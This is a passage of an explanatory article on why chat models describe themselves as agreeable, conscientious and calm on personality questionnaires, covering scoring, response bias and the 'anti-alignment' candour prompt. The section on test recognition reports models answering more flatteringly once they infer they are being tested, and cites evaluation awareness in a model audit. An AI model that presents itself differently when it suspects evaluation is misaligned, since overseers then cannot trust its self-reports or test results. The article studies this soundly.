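# Positive bias in language models' personality self-reports and the use of anti-alignment prompts against it

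## What happens when a language model fills in a personality questionnaire?

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, such as "I worry about things", that respondents rate by how well each one describes them. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and score the answers as they would a person's. The model's ratings are called its self-report. Chat models tend to describe someone agreeable, conscientious and calm, whether they answer as themselves or as an invented person. This is called positive bias, a systematic shift in self-report scores towards traits that people approve of, relative to a stated human baseline (the distribution of answers from real respondents).

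Developers and users read personality scores as a guide to how a model will behave, including how prone it is to risky choices. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) point out in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that social scientists increasingly use models as stand-ins for human participants. These simulations would mislead researchers if the simulated participants were calmer and kinder than real people.

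### The Big Five and how a score comes about

Most of this work uses the Big Five, a model that describes personality by the degree to which someone has each of five traits. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and willingness to entertain new ideas. Conscientiousness is self-control, diligence and attention to detail. Extraversion is energy and sociability, and agreeableness is kindness and readiness to cooperate. Neuroticism is proneness to anxiety, irritability and low mood. Some questionnaires instead score its opposite, emotional stability, so a high score means low neuroticism.

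Many of the statements, or items, come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. One widely used set has 300 items. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, shortened it to 120, or 24 for each trait. Respondents rate each item from 1 ("Very Inaccurate") to 5 ("Very Accurate").

Scoring takes two steps. On a forward-keyed item, where agreement raises the trait score, the answer counts as it stands. On a reverse-keyed item, where agreement lowers the trait score, the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, so that a 5 on "I keep my cool" adds only 1 point to neuroticism. The points then go into a sum, or into an average if the researcher wants to stay on the 1-to-5 scale. Here is a four-item neuroticism scale with two imaginary respondents:

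| Statement | Keying | Calm respondent | Respondent who agrees with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about things | forward | answers 2, scores 2 | answers 5, scores 5 |
| I panic easily | forward | answers 1, scores 1 | answers 5, scores 5 |
| I keep my cool | reverse | answers 5, scores 1 | answers 5, scores 1 |
| I remain calm under pressure | reverse | answers 4, scores 2 | answers 5, scores 1 |
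| Total (possible range 4 to 20) | | 6 | 12 |

The second respondent has claimed both to panic easily and to keep cool. The two answers cancel out, and the total lands on the exact midpoint, only because the scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Real scales are often unbalanced. Johnson prioritized internal consistency (how closely the answers to a scale's items move together) over balance, and the neuroticism scale of the 120-item version has 17 forward-keyed items and 7 reverse-keyed ones. Someone who answered 5 to every item would average about 3.8 on it and look distinctly neurotic because of that response habit alone.

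A total of 6 is low only by comparison with other people's totals, so researchers often express differences in human standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread. One standard deviation is a large difference, since someone that far above the average scores higher than about 84 per cent of people.

### From text predictor to respondent

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, given the text so far. It learns to do this in pre-training, on a vast body of books, articles and web pages. A model with no further training is a base model. Given the words "I worry about things", a base model continues the passage in whatever way its training text makes likely, and the speaker could be anyone. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples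 of instructions and good replies (instruction tuning), and on judgements by people or other AI systems about which of several replies is better. They do this partly for alignment, which means bringing the model's behaviour into line with human values and intentions. The trained model answers as a fairly constant character, called the default persona, when it has no other role. Most models open to the public have gone through post-training, which is why most evaluation research concentrates on them, according to *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

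A researcher gives a language model a questionnaire by writing a prompt that contains an instruction, one or more items and the answer scale. The prompt usually also asks the model to answer only with numbers. A script collects the numbers, reverses the answers to reverse-keyed items and computes the trait scores. Researchers differ in almost every other part of the procedure.

Studies differ in how many items they put in each prompt. Meyer and colleagues put each of the 300 items in a fresh chat, so that no answer could depend on an earlier one. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, sent a 100-item questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20, opened a new session for every batch and required exactly as many numbers in reply as there were items. A model's limits sometimes restrict this number. Bai, Huang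 and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, got only about 50 answers when they submitted all 120 items of Johnson's questionnaire to DeepSeek in a single request, so they settled on six batches of 20. They also noticed that the model occasionally picked answers at random, so they made it justify every choice.

Researchers also have to identify the answer in the model's reply, since a chat model may add a sentence or two about being an AI to the number it gives. Meyer and colleagues restricted the output to valid answers for models they could run themselves, and used pattern matching to extract the number from commercial models' replies. Other researchers ignore the written reply and look at the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

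How many times a questionnaire needs to be run depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so one run is enough. Meyer and colleagues took this approach. Above zero the answers vary between runs, so Salecha and colleagues averaged 30 runs per model, and Bai and colleagues, at a temperature of 0.7, ran some tests 300 times. This variation comes from sampling one model, so it is a poor measure of how much individuals differ.

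According to IPIP, slight variations in item order or in the number of answer options have little effect on human respondents' results. But Ye and colleagues cite several studies in which rewording the prompt or reordering the answer options systematically shifted language models' answers. They also warn of contamination, because the items are public and a model's training text may well contain them.

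### Whose personality the score describes

The same ratings can serve quite different purposes, and "biased" means something different in each.

In the simplest case, the model answers as its default persona. Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 models as one such respondent and compared them with 20,993 people who had taken the same questionnaire. A model is positively biased if its scores are more flattering than the average of this general human sample. Those scores may still be accurate, since an assistant trained to be patient may really be more agreeable than the average person. Some items, such as "I like to go to parties", barely apply to an assistant. Salecha and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself, under prompts with few items and prompts with many. They used human data only as the unit of measurement. If a model's neuroticism score changes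 with the number of items in the prompt, at least one of the two scores must be wrong, whatever the model is really like.

A model can also answer as a specific person described in the prompt. The description may be as short as "You are a 23-year-old woman" (one of the profiles that Bai and colleagues used) or as long as a 2,000-word life story. The model is biased if it makes the character kinder, tidier or calmer than that person would report. The proper baseline is the person's own completed questionnaire. An invented character has no such baseline, and Bai and colleagues instead checked whether repeated tests of one profile gave stable scores and whether a clustering algorithm could tell two profiles apart by their scores. A character could pass both checks even if the model made it far too nice.

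The most ambitious use is to simulate a population. Bai and colleagues drew skeleton profiles (age, sex, education, occupation and the like) from a census dataset, had the model expand them into 600 full descriptions, tested each one, and compared the average traits at different ages with curves from human surveys. Here the distribution of traits matters, so errors about single characters do no harm if they cancel out. A simulated population can be biased because its averages are wrong, and it can also have too little spread or change with age in the wrong way. The baseline has to be a sample of the population that the profiles represent. This is hard to arrange, and Bai and colleagues concede that their census data are dated and differ considerably from today's population.

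In simulated populations, positive bias can also enter through the profiles, which the model often writes along with the answers. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) used automated sentiment analysis on such profiles and found that they became more positive as the model supplied more of the detail. A positive answer may therefore accurately reflect a positive profile, and telling the model to answer candidly would not change that profile.

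These uses are easy to confuse because they share a questionnaire, a model and often a headline result ("low neuroticism"). But a model whose default persona reports little anxiety might still play an anxious person well, and a model that plays individuals recognisably might still produce a population with hardly any anxious people.

### Looking good and saying yes

The usual explanation of positive bias is social desirability bias, the tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good. Salecha and colleagues note that people prefer low neuroticism and high scores on the other four Big Five traits, so a respondent trying to impress has a clear direction in which to shift each score.

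Response bias is a tendency to use one end of the answer scale whatever the statement says. Its best-known form is acquiescence, or yea-saying, which the second respondent in the table above shows. Some authors also count social desirability as response bias, but the narrow sense is more useful here because the two habits produce different answer patterns. A respondent who wants to look calm answers 1 to "I panic easily" and 5 to "I keep my cool". These answers are consistent, and they push the neuroticism score to the bottom of the range. A yea-sayer answers 5 to both, so the answers contradict each other. Meyer and colleagues use this contrast to separate trait from response bias statistically. They note a drawback, which is that their method counts social desirability as part of the trait and so cannot distinguish it from a pleasant personality.

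Psychologists use different tools to deal with both habits in people. Reverse-keyed items detect yea-saying, but imperfectly, because a respondent can also misread a reversed or negated statement. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as synthetic survey respondents, found that every model separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed wording less sharply than people do. In several models, almost all of the apparent yea-saying came from the reverse-keyed items, which fits misreading better than a general tendency to agree.

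Balanced keying doesn't correct for social desirability, so psychologists use lie scales. These are sets of statements that would be admirable if true but are true of almost nobody, such as never having disliked anyone. A respondent who endorses many of them is probably giving flattering answers elsewhere too. Some personality questionnaires include a social-desirability component. One is the EPQR-A, a short form of the Eysenck personality questionnaire, which researchers have given to language models in more than one language, according to *The Personality Trap* (2026). Lie scales are poorly suited to a model's default persona. They work on people because every adult has lost their temper or told a fib at some point. A chat model has no such past, so its claim to a spotless record may be odd without being a lie. The scales make more sense when the model plays a human being, who should have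 the usual failings.

Psychologists also produce the distortion on purpose. In an instructed-faking study, they ask one group to answer honestly and another to answer as if applying for a job they badly want. The difference between the groups' scores shows which scales faking changes, and by how much. Researchers can do the same with a model by adding one line to the prompt, and that line can just as easily ask the model to describe itself less favorably.

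### A request for candour

An anti-alignment prompt is an instruction, added to the questionnaire, to avoid appearing perfect or overly positive and to choose neutral or negative answers where they fit. It changes the model's input but not its weights, the numerical parameters set during training.

The term "anti-alignment prompt" comes from Bai and colleagues, who tried one on their simulated population because they suspected that alignment training had made the model favour positive expression. Their prompt included the sentence "Do not attempt to appear perfect, overly positive, or idealized." Despite its name, the prompt does not remove safety training or tell the model to break a rule. Human respondents routinely get much the same request. IPIP's sample instructions, for example, tell people to describe themselves honestly, as they are now and not as they would like to be, and promise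 to keep their answers confidential.

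## How far do chat models lean towards desirable traits?

The lean looked very large in *Agentic Society* (Bai, Sun and Yin, 2024), which had GLM-4, a chat model from Zhipu AI, play about 60 people drawn from census data. GLM-4 expanded each person's data into a prose portrait, then answered Johnson's 120-item questionnaire in character. Depending on the age group, its average scores were 90 to 94 for agreeableness, 87 to 94 for conscientiousness and 6 to 19 for neuroticism. In the large national surveys from Britain and Germany used for comparison, every age-group mean on every trait was between 41 and 55.

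The portraits were already flattering before the questionnaire began. One row of the census data described a divorced 39-year-old woman with a doctorate and a job in state government. GLM-4's portraits of her described her as resilient, compassionate, elegantly dressed and sought out for advice. When GLM-4 had to explain its answers for a government professional of this kind, it justified the lowest rating for "Dislike myself" by citing the positive self-image implicit in the background, although the census data contain nothing about self-image.

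### Two scales that both centre on 50

A gap of more than 40 points means little here because GLM-4's scores and the human means are almost certainly on different scales. The human means come from *Age Differences in the Big Five Across the Life Span* (Donnellan and Lucas, 2008), which reports T scores. A T score places a respondent relative to a reference group, in this case people aged 30 to 34 in the same country, whose mean is 50 and whose standard deviation is 10. If GLM-4's figures were also T scores, its characters in their thirties, with an average agreeableness of 93, would be more than four standard deviations above the human mean, a level that fewer than one person in 30,000 reaches.

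The scoring software suggests a different reading, in which the scores in *Agentic Society* are percentiles (the share of a comparison group that scores lower). Bai, Sun and Yin adapted NeuroQuestAI's *Five Factor E*, a free library that takes a respondent's answers, sex and age. Its sample output includes a score of 4.34 for one facet (a component of a trait), which is implausibly low for a T score. The figure cannot be a percentage of the possible range either, because each facet has 4 items in the 120-item version and 10 in the 300-item version, so such percentages would move in steps of 6.25 or 2.5. *PsyAgent* (2026), which describes a way of building agents with set personalities, uses a scorer based on the same code and calls the output percentiles. *Agentic Society* never names its unit, so this is an inference, but no other reading fits the numbers as well.

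Converting a percentile to a T score takes one formula, if the trait follows a bell curve:

T = 50 + 10 × Φ⁻¹(percentile / 100)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For the characters in their thirties, average agreeableness was 92.8. Φ⁻¹(0.928) is 1.46, so the T score is 64.6. The British mean for that age group is 50.4, so the gap is 14 points rather than the 42 that the printed figures suggest. The table shows the gaps for all five traits in human standard deviations.

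| Trait (ages 30 to 39) | GLM-4 figure | British mean (T score) | Gap if GLM-4's figure is a T score | Gap if it is a percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 92.8 | 50.4 | +4.2 | +1.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 92.7 | 50.4 | +4.2 | +1.4 |
| Neuroticism | 10.8 | 49.9 | −3.9 | −1.2 |
| Openness | 21.8 | 49.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | 47.8 | 49.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

About a third of the apparent gap remains, which is still a large lean, since the typical character would be kinder than roughly nine people in ten. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because averaging percentiles before converting them understates extreme scores. The human comparison is also rough, because Donnellan and Lucas measured each trait with three items from a different questionnaire.

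Bai, Sun and Yin concluded that GLM-4 came close to real people only in extraversion. That conclusion still holds after the conversion, because an average person scores 50 on either scale. Their comparison of age trends is more doubtful. They thought it realistic that conscientiousness rose from the twenties to the fifties, as it does in the human surveys. But *Five Factor E* takes the respondent's age as an input, and *PsyAgent* describes age and sex as the context for its norms. If the library compared each character with people of the same age, it had already removed the normal effect of ageing, and a realistic population would score about 50 at every age.

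In the follow-up with DeepSeek V3 and 600 characters, Bai and colleagues again found agreeableness and conscientiousness above the human curves, by 34 and 38 points, and neuroticism 32 points below. These model scores are probably percentiles as well, because the questionnaire was the same and the distances are implausibly large for T scores. If so, each distance is about one standard deviation. The lean in simulated people therefore appears in two models from different developers, and the larger sample gives a slightly smaller estimate.

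Openness is an exception. People generally approve of openness, so a model that chose the flattering answer would raise it, but GLM-4's characters scored below average at every age. Their average fell from the 45th percentile in the late teens to the 14th in the sixties. DeepSeek's characters also became much less open with age, a far steeper decline than in real people. Stereotypes about older people or portraits built around conventional careers would produce such a decline. GLM-4 gave one character a neutral 3 on "Am attached to conventional ways" after assuming a structured and perhaps traditional career path.

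### Anxious models in Russian

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) reports much less flattering scores. The researchers gave 11 psychological inventories to 22 models, working entirely in Russian. Twenty of the models were multilingual, from developers such as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the other two were Russian models, Yandex's Alice and Sber's GigaChat. Each model completed every inventory several times at different temperatures.

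Some of the results show the expected positive bias. On the lie scale of the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older yes-or-no questionnaire, 18 of the 22 models had elevated scores. The exceptions were GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The prompt told the models "You are a human", so the lie scale suited them better than it would suit a default persona. On an attachment questionnaire, which classifies how people behave in close relationships, the dominant style was secure in 17 of the 21 models that answered. Gemma 3, GigaChat and gpt-oss-20b were classified as fearful-avoidant, which means wanting closeness but distrusting it, and gpt-oss-120b was classified as anxious-preoccupied.

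Yet almost all the models scored high on neuroticism on the same Eysenck inventory, with Gemma 3 and GigaChat scoring highest. Most also had raised scores on the Buss-Durkee Hostility Inventory, especially for suspicion, negativism and indirect hostility. Qwen3 had the highest aggression score.

How much a high neuroticism score counts against emotional stability depends on what it is compared with. Fedorinina and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 100 and did not use population norms. If 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest possible scores, a model that answers "yes" to 14 of the inventory's 24 neuroticism questions scores 58, whether the average person says "yes" to 8 of them or to 16. The score shows that the model endorses many statements about nerves and low moods, but not that it endorses more of them than people do.

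The study by Fedorinina and colleagues includes one small comparison with people. Fifteen Russian-speaking volunteers aged 22 to 33 completed the inventories and then had their usual chatbot do the same. The chatbots reported less anxiety and depression than their users and more secure attachment, but scored higher on several scales of aggression, hostility and social desirability. Their greater hostility is harder to reconcile with positive bias than their lower anxiety. Fifteen people are too few for a population baseline, and the chatbots' memory functions may have tied some answers to the user.

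### Why the Russian results differ

Testing in Russian may have changed the meaning of some items, and the models may have learned from Russian text to describe themselves differently. But the same models gave flattering answers on the lie scale and attachment measures, also in Russian, so the language did not make all their answers more negative. The highest neuroticism scores came from one Russian model and one from Google, which suggests the effect does not depend on where a model was developed. Fedorinina and colleagues plan to repeat the study in English, which would test the effect of language directly.

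There is more evidence that the choice of inventory affects the results. The Russian study also included the 16PF, which measures 16 narrower traits. The models' lowest average was 34.7 out of 100 for vigilance, a scale that runs from trusting to suspicious. Yet the same models scored high for suspicion on the hostility inventory. The two scores are not strictly comparable without norms, but the first suggests that the models are trusting and the second that they are suspicious.

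*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) found a similar conflict after giving questionnaires and therapy questions to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. All three scored comparatively low on neuroticism in a Big Five inventory. On the 16Personalities test, however, ChatGPT and Gemini most often received "turbulent" types, the test's label for people who are self-conscious and sensitive to stress. The types varied with the prompt, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it again shows that how calm a model appears can depend on the questionnaire.

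The format of the Eysenck inventory could produce part of the difference. It has no neutral option, and its standard key counts a "yes" towards neuroticism on all 24 of the relevant questions, so a model that tends to agree would score high on that trait. Agreement also counts towards hostility on most items of the Buss-Durkee inventory. A tendency to agree does not explain why 18 models got high scores on the lie scale, though, because six of its nine questions count a "no", and a model that said "yes" to everything would get a low score.

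The prompt may also have affected the answers. It told the model to imagine typical situations and give the first answer that came to mind, and many of the models' later explanations described trying to represent an average, emotionally balanced person. Such explanations are an uncertain guide to how a model produced its answers. If they are accurate, they would account for some admitted worries, since ordinary people have them, but not for the elevated lie scores. Playing a human is also not enough to make a model report anxiety, since GLM-4 and DeepSeek played people too and their characters were unusually calm. However, those characters came with admiring descriptions, while the Russian prompt gave the model no life story. Fedorinina and colleagues chose their wording because it produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers, without looking at the scores, so they did not select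 it for unfavourable results.

The Russian results offer little support for the idea that newer models describe themselves as more anxious than older ones. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Luna, both fairly recent, had the lowest neuroticism scores. Luna, which the paper also calls GPT-6-Luna, scored 90.7 out of 100 for emotional stability on the 16PF and reported no symptoms of depression. Gemma 3, which scored high on neuroticism, is older and much smaller. Size, training and developer all vary together, so the comparison cannot show why some models score lower, but it makes a general trend towards anxiety unlikely.

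The inventory is therefore the best-supported explanation, but the language and the prompt have not been ruled out. The 22 models also completed the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire, in Russian. Fedorinina and colleagues released all the answers, so other researchers can compare each model's neuroticism scores on the BFI-2 and the Eysenck inventory. If the BFI-2 scores are low by human standards, neither the Russian language nor the human role can be the main cause of the Eysenck scores. For now, the claim that chat models report emotional stability holds for Big Five questionnaires and should not be extended to every test of anxiety or temperament.

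### Trait by trait

The table brings together the Big Five results. Sizes are in human standard deviations, calculated on the assumption that the GLM-4 and DeepSeek scores are percentiles. For ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, the table gives only the direction.

| | GLM-4 playing about 60 people | DeepSeek V3 playing 600 people | ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | norms in the scoring library | human age curves | direction only |
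| Agreeableness | 1.3 to 1.5 above | about 1 above | high in all three |
| Conscientiousness | 1.1 to 1.6 above | about 1 above | high in Grok and Gemini, lower in ChatGPT |
| Neuroticism | 0.9 to 1.5 below | about 1 below | comparatively low in all three |
| Extraversion | within about 0.2 of average | falls sharply with age | higher in Grok, low in ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Openness | 0.1 to 1.1 below | falls sharply with age | high in all three |

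High agreeableness is the most consistent result. All five models showed it, both when they played census characters and when they were tested as themselves. But it does not extend to every related scale. In the Russian study, warmth had the second-lowest average of the 16PF traits, at 39.3 out of 100, and hostility was often high. A model can agree with Big Five statements about kindness and cooperation but still score as reserved or resentful on another questionnaire.

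Low neuroticism is an equally consistent result on Big Five tests, but a less certain one on other inventories. When Fedorinina and colleagues repeated the tests or changed the temperature, the Eysenck neuroticism scale was also among those whose scores changed most, while scores on the BFI-2 and the 16PF hardly changed. A single run of the Eysenck inventory is therefore a poor basis for calling a model calm or anxious.

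Conscientiousness scores are strongly biased upwards when models simulate people, but they vary by model when chatbots answer as themselves. *When AI Takes the Couch* found ChatGPT less conscientious than Grok and Gemini. GLM-4 and DeepSeek mostly played adults with jobs, and a model can easily write such people as diligent and then play them that way.

Models don't lean in a common direction on extraversion. GLM-4's characters were close to the human average, and the Russian study classed 12 models as introverts and 10 as extraverts. Openness varies with the role, and is high when ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini are the subjects but below average in GLM-4's census characters. Statements about curiosity clearly suit an assistant that discusses art, science and philosophy all day, but they may not suit a character such as a clerk in late middle age. However, the two results come from different models,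 so the role may not be the only cause of the difference.

All these directions are based on total scores, which can hide contradictory answers. Meyer and colleagues calculated profiles for 56 models twice, once from forward-keyed items alone and once from reverse-keyed items alone. They attribute much of the apparent consistency in models' answers to response bias, and they found the problem in larger models as well as small ones. A simple tendency to agree with items regardless of content cannot explain GLM-4's low neuroticism, though, because it would have raised the score on Johnson's unbalanced scale.

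## Do models answer more favourably when they can tell it is a personality test?

Chat models from 2023 and early 2024 described themselves more flatteringly when a prompt contained more of the questionnaire. Salecha and colleagues found this in an experiment published as a preprint in May 2024 and in *PNAS Nexus* that December. They attribute it to social desirability bias, arguing that a model that sees enough items can infer that it is taking a personality test, and its answers then move towards what people admire.

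### From one item to twenty

Each model rated the same 100 Big Five items in batches of 1 to 20, each in a new session, under nearly the same instructions that human respondents get. A model with a settled description of itself should have scored the same at every batch size. GPT-4's scores moved on every trait:

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
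|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, said that an effect of this size never occurs in humans.

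Salecha and colleagues compared eight models using 1 and 10 items per prompt. Llama 2 shifted least, by 0.18 standard deviations, and GPT-4 most, by 1.06, just ahead of Llama 3 at 0.98. GPT-4's lead looks larger in the paper's abstract because its figure there is from 20-item prompts, while Llama 3's is from 10-item prompts. Within each developer's range, the newer or larger model shifted more. GPT-4 shifted more than GPT-3.5 (0.48), and Claude 3 Opus (0.62) shifted more than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku (0.29). The trend is weaker across developers. For example, Haiku, released in 2024, shifted less than OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 2022 (0.37).

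### Could the models recognise the test?

Salecha and colleagues showed the models five randomly chosen items and asked where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, while PaLM 2 did so 55 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 45 per cent. The researchers suggest that models that recognise the test more often also shift their answers more, but the two are only loosely related. Claude 3 recognised the items about as reliably as GPT-4, yet neither Claude model shifted much more than half as far as GPT-4 did.

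In a more direct test, the prompt stated that GPT-4 was completing a Big Five personality survey. Its answers moved in the desirable direction even when the prompt contained a single item, and by about as much as with five items and no label. This is the best evidence for the recognition account, because a one-item prompt has no earlier items or answers that could influence the reply.

Other variations ruled out simpler causes. The shift was about as large with paraphrased items, so it does not depend on memorised wording. The models could still have recognised the test, though, because a paraphrased question about worrying is still recognisably a personality question. Shuffling the items, either all together or within each trait, made little difference, and the shift persisted at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

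Only reversing the items reduced the shift much. With every item reverse-keyed, mostly by adding negations, GPT-4's average shift fell from 0.81 points to 0.38, or from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. With every item forward-keyed, it was 0.76 points. Salecha and colleagues conclude that yea-saying cannot account for the whole effect. It is also doubtful that yea-saying explains the reduction. If a growing tendency to agree had inflated the shift, the original questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have produced a shift between those of the two altered versions, but its shift was the largest of the three. The reduction may instead have occurred because GPT-4 handled negated statements less well.

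### A change within one model

The experiment measures how much a model's answers change with context, not how far they are from people's answers. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives a rough human baseline from the Big Five Inventory, another questionnaire with a 1-to-5 scale. People average 3.55 for conscientiousness, 3.66 for agreeableness and 3.04 for neuroticism. With one item per prompt, GPT-4's scores were similar, at 3.25, 3.64 and 2.87, but its openness was well below the human average of 3.98. With 20 items per prompt, it was about 0.9 standard deviations more conscientious than people, 1.0 more agreeable and 1.2 less neurotic. Its openness also rose a lot, but from such a low starting point that it ended only about 0.2 standard deviations above the human average.

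Four of the five one-item averages are within about 0.3 points of the scale's midpoint, so they aren't necessarily more honest than the 20-item scores. A model could get such scores by describing a balanced character, or by choosing the neutral option because a statement about parties means little to a chatbot in an otherwise empty session. In the second case, a longer prompt would move GPT-4 from non-committal answers to those of its default persona. Because that persona is pleasant, the change would look like social desirability bias even if it had nothing to do with recognising a test.

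### The pull of earlier answers

A 20-item prompt also lets the model see its own earlier answers. A high rating for kindness early in the list may make a high rating for patience more likely later, so a slight positive bias could become a strong one just because the model keeps its answers consistent.

The best evidence for such a pull comes from questionnaires given one item at a time within a single conversation, a format that *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for running questionnaires on language models, calls sequential. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 120 items, either sequentially or with a fresh session for each item. Keeping the conversation usually made answers more consistent. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, gave the same rating under all three orders of the answer options for 45 per cent of items in fresh sessions and 91 per cent with the conversation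 kept. The personality profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo also differed greatly between the two formats, but Sandhan and colleagues do not say whether either format produced more flattering profiles.

Before each new item, they then rewrote the conversation so that the model appeared to have chosen the neutral option every time. The models had originally picked that option for two or three of the 120 items. With the altered history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo picked it for 30 to 35, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B picked it for all 120.

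Earlier answers can therefore change later ones, in some models completely. But the false record repeated a single letter, and copying a letter is much simpler than keeping up an admirable character across differently worded items. To test the consistency account properly, researchers would have to give the model a false record of coherent but unflattering answers, high on some items and low on others, and see whether its later answers fit the same character.

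*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that the conversation affects the scores. Tosato and colleagues gave 25 open-source models two questionnaires sequentially, in 250 random orders, and found that reordering alone could shift the scores considerably. This is compatible with Salecha and colleagues' finding that order had almost no effect, because they compared averages over many runs, and an average can stay the same while individual orders push the score up or down. Tosato and colleagues also found that keeping the conversation made answers steadier in models with more than 50 billion parameters but much less steady in smaller ones, so not all models drift towards consistency.

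Consistency with earlier answers cannot explain why GPT-4 gave a more flattering answer to a single labelled item. It could still add to the shift in longer prompts, which can be tested with Salecha and colleagues' published conversations. The model gives its first answer in a batch of 20 after seeing all the items but before answering any others. If the answers become more flattering down the list, earlier answers contribute a lot to the shift, but if the first answers are as flattering as the last, they contribute little.

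Even if recognising the test causes the whole shift, the model may not be trying to look good. The words "Big Five personality survey" also make it more likely that the model will continue as texts about such surveys usually do. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model trained on text about a questionnaire may reproduce the profile expected from the scientific literature. The labelled item shows that GPT-4's answers depend on what it takes the task to be, but it cannot distinguish self-presentation from imitation of such texts.

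### Replications and newer models

The closest replication uses health questionnaires. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 in April 2025. Each model played a random member of the public and completed questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and general lifestyle. It completed each questionnaire 100 times with every item in a separate session and 100 times with all the items together. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly more favourable when the items came together. GPT-4o mini's depression score, for example, fell from 17.5 out of 27 to 5.6. The two exceptions were on the drinking questionnaire, where GPT-4o's answers hardly changed and GPT-4o mini reported more alcohol use, the opposite of what social desirability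 predicts.

O'Malley thinks recognition of the test is the most likely cause but stresses that the experiment cannot isolate it, because a full questionnaire is also longer, has a more clinical tone, and mixes positive and negative items.

The scores suggest that more context may instead have made the simulated people more realistic. When given the items separately, the models portrayed a typical member of the public as moderately to severely anxious and depressed. Real people average about 3 points on both the anxiety and depression scales, so the more favourable scores were also closer to those of real people. On the lifestyle questionnaire, the models scored 60 to 64 out of 100 when given the items separately and 71 to 75 when given them all together, against a human average of 74. O'Malley treats the human figures only as a rough guide, because the prompt gave no age or sex. Still, scores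 moved towards the human average in almost every comparison. By contrast, GPT-4's Big Five scores moved from near the human average to well beyond it on every trait except openness. The health results therefore confirm that context changes self-reports, but they are weak evidence that recognising a test makes a model answer more favourably.

O'Malley's models all date from 2024, and direct evidence on later ones is scarce. GPT-5 still gives flattering answers. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, it averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness, 4.27 for agreeableness and 2.11 for neuroticism over 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory. Changing its reasoning effort hardly affected these averages. But these scores alone do not show whether recognising the test contributes to them.

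Current models often suspect that they are being tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readouts linked awareness of a test to something the model did in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A personality questionnaire is probably easier to recognise than most such audits, so researchers can no longer assume that a model will not recognise it. It is much less clear how this suspicion affects the answers. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of how much, or in which direction, awareness of a test changed the model's behaviour.

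Salecha and colleagues' design is harder to use today because it relies on models being less likely to recognise the test from one item than from 20, and recent models can identify what a single item measures. Han and colleagues gave 21 models individual items from four psychological questionnaires, along with the list of traits or values that each questionnaire measures. The models matched items to the right trait with an average score of 0.94 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure (F1), and GPT-5 scored 1.00. When asked to produce a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed by 0.1 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale. The models were told that the items came from a questionnaire, so these results do not show that a model would notice this unprompted. If it does, its answers to single items may already be as flattering as its answers to 20 at once.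 Comparing the two would then show no shift even in a model with a strong positive bias, and researchers would need to hide the items in ordinary conversation to get a neutral comparison.

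## Is the lean a trait or a habit of using one end of the scale?

A model can get a high agreeableness score by describing a kind person, or by agreeing with almost everything on a scale with few reverse-keyed items. In June 2026, Meyer and colleagues separated these two possibilities using answers from 56 instruction-tuned models to the 300-item IPIP questionnaire. They found that models differ mainly in response bias, and concluded that the models' apparent profiles are largely a measurement artefact. Their evidence is strong for comparisons between models, but it has much less bearing on whether models as a group describe themselves too favourably.

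### Splitting an answer into two parts

Meyer and colleagues start from a simple equation for a respondent's answer, x, to one item:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

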